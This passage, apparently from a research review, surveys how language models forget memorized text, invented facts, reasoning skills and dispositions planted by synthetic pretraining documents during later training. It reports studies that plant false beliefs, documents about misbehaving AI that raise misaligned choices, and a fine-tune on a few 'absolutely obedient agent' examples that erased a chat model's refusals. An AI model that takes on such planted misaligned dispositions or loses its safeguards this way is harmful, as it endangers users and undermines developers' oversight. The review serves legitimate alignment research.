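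When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized the texts. This was true even with 256 copies within 12,000 updates, after which training continued for another 36,000. When the copies appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorized more than one that saw the same copies spread over the whole of training.

Spacing had a similar effect in the main models. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, because five times as much other text separated the copies. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to show any memorization.

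Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, had tentatively recommended the middle, because examples that models memorized early were more likely to stay memorized. The two findings may be compatible, because Leybzon and Kervadec tracked what models memorized during training, and text that a model memorizes early may be text that keeps recurring. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, much memorization happened very early. Throughout training, updates on other data tended to push the models toward forgetting the most heavily repeated sequences, which suggests that repetition preserved them.

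### A single exposure in OLMo 2

Hubble's clearest forgetting curves come from texts with 256 copies. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed documents that a model trained on only once. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. This stage covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. The institute had released its own run and the means to reconstruct the order of its data, so Banaei and colleagues could start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order, replacing only about 0.2% of the training chunks with their own documents. This made the institute's model an unusually good control.

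They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, and matched each pair for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and a search for shared passages of 40 words or more found neither document in earlier training data.

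The held-out arXiv partners, which the model never saw, still gained 0.042 nats per token over the control (a nat is a unit of natural-log probability), probably because the insertions included so many other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper itself added only another 0.023. Without the partners for comparison, familiarity with similar papers would have been mistaken for memory of the inserted paper, and it made up most of the gain.

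At the end of midtraining, a single exposure still raised a document's log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, averaged over all the sources, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document had gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

In scores from 24 checkpoints, the effect was practically zero before a document appeared, jumped at the next checkpoint, and then shrank. Both models trained on the same data after that point, and nothing in the data contradicted the documents, so the shrinkage was decay rather than overwriting.

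The table compares the measured retention with two simple curves, each evaluated at the middle of the range. One is the toy curve from the earlier calculation. In the other, retention falls by a constant fraction per update, at a rate chosen to match the first row.

| Updates since exposure | Measured retention | Toy curve | Constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 63% | 68% |
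| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% | 28% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 26% | 3% |

The model still kept about a fifth after 14,000 updates, whereas a constant rate of loss would have left almost nothing. So a long tail like the toy curve's is realistic, at least for this stage. Part of the tail may come from the training schedule, because updates became smaller during midtraining and disturbed old traces less. The measured figures are also upper bounds, because checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and the first reading therefore came about 500 updates late on average, after some of the fastest fading.

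The gains from separate exposures also added up almost exactly, as assumed in the toy calculation. ArXiv papers with 32 copies gained 0.726 nats per token, about 31 times as much as papers with one copy.

### Why the finished model seems to have forgotten nothing

Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of a single exposure to a document fades, but they would have concluded that it never does if they had tested only the finished model. In that model, documents from early in midtraining were about as detectable as documents from late in it.

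The explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. In this stage it fell in a straight line to zero. An early document therefore made a strong impression that had a long time to fade, while a late one made a weak impression that had little time to fade. The two effects almost cancel:

| When the document appeared | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
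|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Banaei and colleagues note that a document's place in training also determines which data surrounds it, and they could not separate the effect of the surrounding data from that of the learning rate.

Other experiments make the learning rate a convincing explanation. When Jagielski and colleagues cut it tenfold partway through training an image classifier, the model forgot examples from just before the cut more slowly than examples from just after it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs with a constant learning rate, so the rate was no lower for late examples than for early ones. In those runs, the median exposure of the planted strings was 3.68 when they were placed early, 8.74 when placed in the middle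 and 13.29 when placed late.

The most direct evidence comes from *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that finds web pages by generating their identifiers. How much the model learned from an exposure depended on the learning rate at that moment, and how much it then forgot depended on the sum of the learning rates of all later updates. The training didn't use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, so the forgetting came from interference by later updates. OLMo's midtraining did use weight decay, but its published settings imply that this shrank the contributions of earlier updates by less than a tenth over the whole stage, which is too little to explain a loss of four fifths.

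Adding up the learning rates used after a text appears also helps reconcile OLMo with Hubble, whose models forgot early texts even though they were trained on them at about six times the learning rate used for late ones. Hubble's learning rates were much higher overall and never fell to zero. Their sum after the first quarter of training is roughly eight times the sum after OLMo's early documents, and the two projects used batches of about the same size. The comparison is rough, because Hubble's texts had up to 256 copies and its models were at an earlier stage of training. But it suggests that the number of tokens or updates is a poor measure of how much forgetting to expect, since training on a billion tokens can erase much more at a high learning rate than at a low one.

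Banaei and colleagues then put both models through OLMo's official post-training recipe, whose learning rates add up to only about a quarter of midtraining's. Relative to its size at the end of midtraining, the average effect fell to 70% after SFT, rose to 90% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and ended at 89% after RL. Most documents had already been through their fastest fading before post-training began, so these percentages don't include that loss.

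The rise after SFT is also odd, since the models did not see the documents again. Differences between documents grew at the same time, and the effect kept shrinking relative to that spread, to 77% of its earlier value. Which documents had the largest effects also changed substantially, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a document's effect before and after post-training. So what a model remembers can change a lot even when the average effect is stable.

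### Fluency that looks like memory

A log-probability gain of 2% per token is far too small to let a model recite a document. Yet models sometimes reproduce long sequences that seem to occur only once in their training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argued in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that most such cases are illusions.

Huang and colleagues first looked at sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce. Of these, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They inspected the rarer ones by hand. About 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt already, and 21% were slight variants of other text, which a search for exact matches had missed. Another 17% continued an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list, and 8% combined common patterns according to a rule in the prompt. A model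 can complete many of these without having been trained on the sequence.

Huang and colleagues then tested single exposures by planting sequences in one batch, training for 200 more steps, and measuring the longest stretch that the model could reproduce. With a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, and larger batches shortened the stretch. When they shuffled the tokens into nonsense, it reproduced about 5. Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024, so they consider it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters could memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure.

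Models can predict part of even a truly memorized passage without having seen it. After a smaller model had seen planted sequences many times, a control model that had never seen those sequences correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the first model recited. Later checkpoints and larger models memorized longer sequences, presumably because they could already predict more of each sequence and had less left to store.

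Tirumala and colleagues' scoring method weakens the evidence for their forgetting baseline. The score counts every correct guess, and larger models guess more tokens correctly in text they have never seen, so the baseline would rise with model size even if every model had completely forgotten the batch. Some real memory probably remained, since immediate repeats raised the baseline, though only by about a percentage point.

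### What a disposition would change

All these experiments score an exact string, but a disposition has no exact string to score. Wording matters even for the same document. When Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX source of some arXiv papers and then scored text extracted from the PDFs, only about 35% of the gain carried over, with a wide margin of error. Much of what fades in these experiments may therefore be tied to the exact form of the text, which a tendency such as honesty does not depend on. The closest parallel to a disposition is the gain on arXiv papers that the model never saw, which could only have come from what many documents had in common. That gain was larger than the gain from inserting a paper itself.

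The exposures were also isolated, so nothing renewed the memory once the insertions stopped. If later training text mostly supports a disposition, the disposition would decay more slowly than these curves suggest.

No later data contradicted the planted text, so the curves don't show how fast contrary examples would overwrite a tendency to be honest.

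## How facts are lost, and what remains of them

Facts do not depend on exact wording, so experiments on them can show whether a model forgets content as quickly as it forgets text.

### Invented facts in OLMo

Chang and colleagues made the first detailed measurement. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, the open model family that includes OLMo 2, and inserted the passages into its usual data. Forty passages appeared once. Another 40 appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 appeared just as often but in different words each time. Training then continued without the passages for another 1,500 steps.

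Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences, five for each of three depths of learning. The first five repeated the passage word for word, and the next five paraphrased it. The last five required the model to combine several statements. For example, the passage reports that the government opened embassies on two of Jupiter's moons and later signed a pact, and the model has to name the agreement that resulted from the government's diplomacy with those moons.

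The log-probability of the right ending jumped after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. A later checkpoint, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, gained no more per exposure than an earlier one trained on 170 billion.

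After the last exposure, retention fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the original gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in steps (the reported values imply base-10 logarithms). For copied sentences from repeated passages, the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle of the study's range of checkpoints lost 25% per tenfold increase. On the fitted line, its retention is about 80% after 15 steps, 55% after 150 and 30% after 1,500.

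Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line is logarithmic, so unlike a power law it reaches zero, after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. They infer that a model can't learn a fact that recurs less often than that, because each gain is gone before the next exposure. But that point is about 17 times beyond their last measurement. The single-exposure experiment on OLMo 2 followed documents much further and still found 19% of the effect after 12,000 to 16,000 updates, compared with about 6% on this line. The comparison is rough because the learning rate was falling toward zero in that experiment, but it doesn't support a point of complete loss.

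The results of *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining data, also fit poorly with a simple threshold. Its model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. The paper reports a change of −5.2% for facts with more than 1,000 occurrences and +8% for facts with ten or fewer, so frequent repetition evidently does not guarantee that a model keeps a fact.

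### Do paraphrases last longer?

Chang and colleagues report that models forget duplicated passages faster than paraphrased ones. Duplicates gave a larger initial gain, but about a thousand steps after the last exposure, both were at similar levels. The table shows the share of the gain lost per tenfold increase in steps, for checkpoints trained on about 500 billion tokens.

| Model and training | Copied sentences | Reworded sentences | Combined statements |
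|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, duplicates | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 7B, paraphrases | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| 1B, duplicates | 24% | 22% | 19% |
| 1B, paraphrases | 26% | 26% | 19% |
| 7B, small batches, duplicates | 31% | 29% | 26% |
| 7B, small batches, paraphrases | 31% | 32% | 26% |

Paraphrasing slowed forgetting a little in the first pair of rows and not at all in the other two. More consistently, the model forgot individual statements faster than what it could infer by combining them, though not at every checkpoint. This modestly supports the idea that abstract lessons outlast specific ones. But the gain was smallest for these inferences, and the line fitted them least well.

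Reworded sentences faded about as fast as copied ones in every row, so the models forgot the content of the facts as well as their exact wording.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the point at which the fitted line reaches zero fell from about 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Most of this drop occurred because a batch one-sixteenth the size needs 16 times as many updates to get through the same text. Counted in updates, the point fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000. The learning rate mattered here as it did for memorized text. The latest 7-billion-parameter checkpoint forgot duplicated passages more slowly than the earlier ones, but not when all the checkpoints trained at the same constant rate.

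### Twenty facts in a row

The later data in those experiments was ordinary pretraining text. O'Neill and colleagues instead used more facts, teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented ones in sequence. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) and merged it into the model before starting on the next.

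They compared two ways of teaching a model facts. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, described what would follow from it in some situation, or contrasted it with common knowledge.

Right after training, models trained on either repeated statements or varied examples could state the fact, but only those trained on varied examples could reliably use it. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might answer that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without addressing the vessel. That answer passes under lenient grading but fails under strict grading. Scores under the two standards differed by 26 to 28 percentage points after repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points after varied examples. Training for eight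 times as many steps on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions. But training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the model could learn to apply the fact without examples of its use.

O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact was taught with repeated statements, and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. They also tried distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Three versions of distillation, all using the same varied prompts, retained between 13% and 31%.

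O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a fact learned in many wordings is harder to forget. They varied how they taught one early fact independently of how they taught the ten facts after it. The table shows final strict accuracy on the early fact, averaged over 24 such facts and three training runs.

| Teaching of the early fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
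| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the model learned the later facts made a difference of 37.6 points, while the way it had learned the early fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1). If facts taught with varied examples lost more at all, it was probably because the model could use them better to begin with.

So variety made the later training less destructive, but it did not make a memory durable. O'Neill and colleagues suggest this may be because 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different texts. They did not control for the size of the change.

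Even with varied examples, teaching the model twenty facts lowered its average score on general knowledge, mathematics and formatting questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of the forgetting may therefore reflect a generally weaker model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model correctly answered 77.4% of application and composition questions about the twenty facts when the relevant fact was in its prompt.

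The facts that the model could no longer use were also not gone, since 69% of their gain in log-probability survived. That figure comes from 54 cases, all from repeated-statement training. In those cases the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 225 of them contained material from a fact it had learned later. (The main text describes this as the newest fact, but the detailed count covers any later one.) When asked about Zorvathine, for example, the model answered with something it had learned since.

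### How an answer disappears before the fact does

Zheng and colleagues designed an experiment to separate storing a fact from being ready to give it as an answer. They trained a small model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the same people, which taught it to answer questions without adding new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

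Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of the final stage, then slowly rose to about 20%. To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints from this stage, each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. The retraining half contained none of the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored near zero. Retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100% for early checkpoints and to 96% for the checkpoint at the end of the stage.

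They explain the result by treating performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, meaning the model's readiness to use that knowledge. The weight changes support this explanation. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, but in the opposite direction for the old questions, undoing what that training had done. Later steps changed the weights in a largely different space, especially in the bottom layers. The model had learned the facts themselves over 80,000 steps of pretraining at a much higher learning rate, and the short fine-tuning left most of them in place.

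Replaying old questions mostly prevented the loss. With 20% of them in the mix, final accuracy on the first group was 77%, compared with 11% without them, and raising the share to 50% added only four points. Even with replay, the model lost its readiness to answer the old questions in the first steps, then regained it while learning the new ones. Freezing the bottom layers, which needs no old data, left accuracy at 44%. Penalizing changes to weights that seem important for the old task, a standard method, barely helped.

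It is still puzzling that questions about new people should disrupt answers about old ones, when the questions have the same form. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found offers a mechanism. They represent each question as a vector with a part that all questions share, of strength $\alpha$, and a part specific to one person. Training on new facts then moves the internal state $h$ of every old question by approximately

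$$\frac{dh}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are spread over all possible cities, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. If they all come from one group of cities, the errors agree, and every old question shifts toward that group. Old facts with answers outside the group then lose to the new answers.

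The experiments matched this prediction. When the new people's answers came from both halves of the list, recall of all the old facts declined slowly. When the new answers came from only one half, recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper.

Recovery depends on whether the shift keeps helping the model predict the new facts. Once the small model had learned the new facts individually, the shift made them harder to predict, and further training reversed it. Training also reversed the shift in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were arbitrary pairings of made-up people with cities and companies, but not when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product gives some clue to its maker, as a car model does to its carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't reverse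 it.

This may also explain the intruding answers in the twenty-fact experiment, where the new answers were highly concentrated because a single sentence was repeated 24 times. However, nobody has checked those models for a common shift.

The same mechanism could hide dispositions. If later examples consistently show one kind of conduct, a shift toward that conduct helps the model on all of them, just as the hint from a product to its maker does. Whatever the shift hides could stay hidden for as long as such training continues.

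One of Zheng and colleagues' preliminary experiments comes close to testing a disposition. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused all the harmful requests on a standard test, for a safety score of 100%. Ten rounds of training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent reduced the score to 0%, and ten rounds on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography test that the original tendency survived, because the refusal examples demonstrate the behavior that the test measures, so the model may have quickly learned a new tendency instead of recovering the old one.

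### The same problems in new words

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tests whether variety protects skills as well as facts. Some well-known recipes teach a model to reason by training it many times on the same thousand or fewer worked solutions. Sheikh made three versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base by fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using a low-rank adapter and the same number of updates for each.

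The first version was trained on 579 problems, with one solution per problem, and saw each solution about eight times. The second was trained on 4,480 problems, with one solution per problem, and saw each solution once. Because these versions differ in both repetition and number of problems, the third version separates the two factors. It was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, just as often, but with a new solution each time.

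Sheikh then continued training each adapter on data that teaches no mathematics. The mildest test was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers. Two harsher tests tripled the learning rate but ran for only 20 updates. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles with answers but no explanations. The table shows accuracy on 221 held-out problems when the model had to reason before answering.

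| Solutions in training | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Harsher, instructions | Harsher, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

All three looked equally good when the reasoning training ended. Only the version that had seen the same texts repeatedly broke down afterward, and the third row rules out the small number of problems as the cause. The direction of the effect held in further runs, with another model family and on an arithmetic task, but its size varied. In the harsher instruction test, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

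As with the invented biographies, most of the loss was suppression. Five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap from the harsher instruction test. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well.

The benefit of variety may be limited to skills the model already has. Before this training, the model already solved 94.7% of these problems, so it had little left to learn. Sheikh also taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could not do before. It learned this less well from repeated solutions, reaching 37.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% after solutions seen once. During mild later training, however, the version with a new solution at every visit lost the most points, and the harsher instruction test eliminated the skill in all three versions.

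### Facts that contradict what a model already knows

Training on varied text does not make every claim equally secure. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, while others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

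They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim, and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted claims survived, and the model often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up much less well. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it.

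Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones in a smaller model. The probes still identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about slightly earlier events. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked.

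All this pressure came through prompts, not further training, so it shows how easily a prompt can dislodge a claim rather than how fast the claim fades. It is still relevant to the forgetting experiments, because most of O'Neill and colleagues' facts deliberately conflict with common knowledge, such as a metal that melts in the cold. Their low retention may not carry over to a fact that contradicts nothing the model knows, like Dora Sloan's birthplace. Ordinary text also keeps restating what the model already knew about metals or gravity, so training on "unrelated" data partly overwrites claims that conflict with that knowledge.

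The same may be true of a planted disposition that contradicts what most of the pretraining data suggests about AI systems. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, and they list values and other non-factual beliefs as a gap in their work.

### Wording, breadth and the size of the update

The evidence for varying the wording is strongest when the measure is how well a model can use what it has just learned. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000, all about the same claim, and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about the claim's indirect consequences. Breadth of subject matter does not explain the improvement, because every document concerned the same claim and because O'Neill and colleagues' recall prompts had a similar effect without adding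 any applications of the fact.

The results on durability seem to conflict. Variety in the original training protected the skill in Sheikh's experiment, but it did not protect the fact in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, where only variety in the later training helped.

A difference in method may reconcile these findings. A low-rank adapter is a product of two small matrices, and the larger these are, the further each later update moves the weights. Repeating solutions made the matrices larger, so when Sheikh continued training the same adapter, later updates moved the model's weights 1.6 times as far. When Sheikh instead merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the pass of training on instructions did not harm the version with repeated solutions, which scored 96.2%. O'Neill and colleagues started a new adapter for every fact, so repetition in an early fact could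 not enlarge later updates in this way, although repetition in the later facts did enlarge them.

On this reading, repeated text is more harmful than varied text in both studies because it leads to larger changes in the weights during later training. That is more convincing than the idea that varied wording stores a fact somewhere safer, which the test of early against later facts contradicts. But it doesn't explain everything. With a new adapter, the version trained on repeated solutions still lost 9.4 points more in the harsher instruction test than the version that saw each solution once, even though the weights of both moved about equally far. No experiment has yet matched the size of the updates and varied only the wording.

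Sheikh's results also include a small comparison between an ability and a habit. Before any training on solutions, the model could solve nearly all the problems when made to reason first, but on its own it began only 39% of its answers with a block of reasoning. Training raised that share to 100% and left the ability about the same. After the harsher instruction test, none of the models Sheikh checked opened such a block on its own, including the one that had seen every solution only once. The human-written answers in the instruction data presumably had no reasoning block either, so training on them overwrote the habit. The model that had seen every solution only once still solved 94.7% of the problems when made to reason, so varied training had preserved its ability to solve them but not its habit of reasoning first.

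## Planted dispositions followed by ordinary training

Sheikh's models lost the habit of reasoning first after training on data that nobody had chosen for the purpose of removing it. Most training that follows a planted disposition is similar. Developers train a model on mathematics, code and everyday requests to make it useful, and any change in its honesty or restraint is a side effect.

### One percent of the corpus

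Tice and colleagues ran the largest controlled experiment on such side effects. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For one model, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data in each stage. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned action, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. The control model was trained on the same web text without these documents.

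Before post-training, the control model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the scenarios that the documents covered, and the treated model chose it in 9%. Tice and colleagues also tested both models on 1,503 scenarios that they had drawn from a textbook and kept out of the documents. The rates there were 40% and 6%, so the treated model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios.

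Both models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The safety examples in this data mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests. Few dealt with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, so the training was nearly unrelated to the planted disposition.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

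| Stage and system prompt | Control | Treated | Gap in points | Share of original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 9.2% | 35.5 | 100% |
| After, no system prompt | 34.9% | 13.2% | 21.7 | 61% |
| After, "You are an AI assistant" | 41.0% | 12.4% | 28.6 | 81% |
| After, asked to be helpful, honest and harmless | 33.5% | 9.3% | 24.2 | 68% |

With the last prompt, the documents made less difference after post-training than before, because the control improved by 11 points while the treated model's rate stayed the same. The prompt that only mentions an AI assistant gives the fairest comparison, because the earlier test also told the model that it was an AI.

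A retention of 61% to 81% is substantial, but memorized text is retained about as well. The OLMo 2 model kept 89% of the average effect of a single exposure through post-training. The two figures use different scales, so they don't show that text lasts longer than dispositions. But the most obvious argument that planted dispositions are especially durable is that they survive post-training at all, and memorized text survives it too. Post-training changes the weights much less than the stages before it. In Tice and colleagues' recipe, the learning rates summed over the whole SFT stage come to only about a ninth of the total for midtraining.

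Effects less closely related to the documents survived post-training less well. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire. Before post-training, the treated model scored lower than the control on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the two differed little on traits such as openness and extraversion. Post-training removed most of the differences in Machiavellianism and psychopathy, although it left most of the gap on the scenarios.

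### Early documents or late ones

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared in training. One version of the model had them only during midtraining, spread through 50 billion tokens. Another finished midtraining without them and was then trained on one billion extra tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives rates of misaligned choices without a system prompt.

| When the aligned documents came | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | Share of gap kept |
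|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% | |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 61% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 28% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 45% |

Documents added latest in training had the largest effect before post-training, but much of that effect disappeared during post-training. The model that saw documents throughout training kept the largest share of its effect, but it had seen eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. With the prompt for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the first and last treated versions both ended at 9%. Each version was trained only once.

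Bad dispositions can persist too. When documents about misbehaving AI came late in training, the model's rate of misaligned choices rose to 67% or 74% before post-training and was still about 45% afterward, 10 or 11 points above the control. The model retained about 40% of the effect, in the same range as for the aligned documents that came late.

Misaligned documents included throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51% before post-training, but the same model ended at 27% after post-training, below the control's 35%. Decay can't explain this reversal because it can only shrink an effect to zero. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily steer a model away from bad conduct if the model represents it clearly. They have no explanation for why misaligned choices also fell sharply at the start of midtraining in the same run, although the share of misaligned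 documents had not changed.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned early on whether the documents' placement in training affected how well their effect persisted. He suspected that their content mattered more, because they resembled the test questions so closely. To check, he proposed fine-tuning a normally pretrained model on the same number and kind of aligned documents, then post-training it and fine-tuning it further. He gave a 50% chance that the effect would persist about as well. He was also surprised that stories about virtuous AI had done so little, because he would have expected them to do more if the documents worked by giving the model a generally better picture of AI.

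Tice and his co-authors replied that they wanted to run such comparisons. They said the stories had a weak effect because they read more like novels and contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave. They also saw a practical reason to plant dispositions early. Later fine-tuning often harms capabilities, so developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for capabilities.

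The version with an extra stage at the end is nearly the experiment Roger asked for, and its effect persisted, so early placement isn't necessary. Roger's point about content has also held up. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include steadfast AI companions, but the 500 million tokens of scenario documents used in midtraining worked far better. In their revised paper, they accept that the scenario documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. The textbook scenarios are some evidence against a purely local effect, but they share the format and many of the themes of the other scenarios.

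Isolating the effect of timing requires holding the documents fixed. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this with a different kind of text in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, into each document in about 10% of a pretraining corpus. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the passage in light of a written constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of training. Another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage, and the two models learned from the same set of tokens. Both then went through the same SFT.

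The model with early reflections followed the constitution better than the model with late reflections, and it made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. The gap on the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller pair of models trained on 100 billion tokens. The model with late reflections did no better on the dilemmas than models without reflections. Late reflections, however, worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers).

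Minder and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence so far that text planting a disposition can have an effect early in training that it can't have late. In Feng and colleagues' matched music experiment, more also remained after early exposure than after late exposure. But Minder and colleagues measured all their main scores after SFT, so the scores can't show whether the models differed in how much they learned or in how much they kept.

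Minder and colleagues had also rewritten the SFT answers in that experiment so that the assistant voiced the same kind of reflection as in pretraining. When they used the original answers instead, the early model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. A control without reflections in pretraining gained much less from the rewritten answers, so those answers alone can't have created the advantage. The early model must have kept something from pretraining that the rewritten answers brought out and the original answers left hidden. Few experiments come this close to showing suppression of a disposition rather than a fact.

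Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The control never cited it because it had never seen it. The early model's habit of citing an article therefore partly survived SFT that contained no examples of it.

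### Fine-tuning a finished assistant

Users and developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for some narrow purpose. To imitate this, Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training, whichever documents they had seen. If post-training had only suppressed what the models learned earlier, the extra training might have brought it back, as the elasticity account of Ji and colleagues predicts.

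Tice and colleagues reported the opposite in a December 2025 draft. In that draft, about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning returned the control and the model with misaligned documents to their rates before post-training, and made the model with aligned documents even better behaved. They called this the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data. The February 2026 revision reports no elasticity in this setting, so the draft is no longer good evidence for it.

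Other results also changed between the draft and the revised paper. In the draft, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 35% of the time after post-training, or 24% when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless. These rates are 13% and 9% in the revised paper. The model trained on misaligned documents did worse than the control after post-training in the draft (60% against 46%), but in the revised paper the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining did better than the control. The set of synthetic documents grew from about 1 billion to 11 billion tokens, and the main treated models were trained on them throughout pretraining instead of only in midtraining. The fine-tuning data also grew, so it is hard to say which change removed the rebound.

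The revised result is weaker evidence of durability than the figure of 728 million tokens suggests. The learning rates in this fine-tuning add up to less than a fifth of those in the earlier SFT and about a fiftieth of those in midtraining. The multiple-choice half of the data also continued to give the models practice with the test's format.
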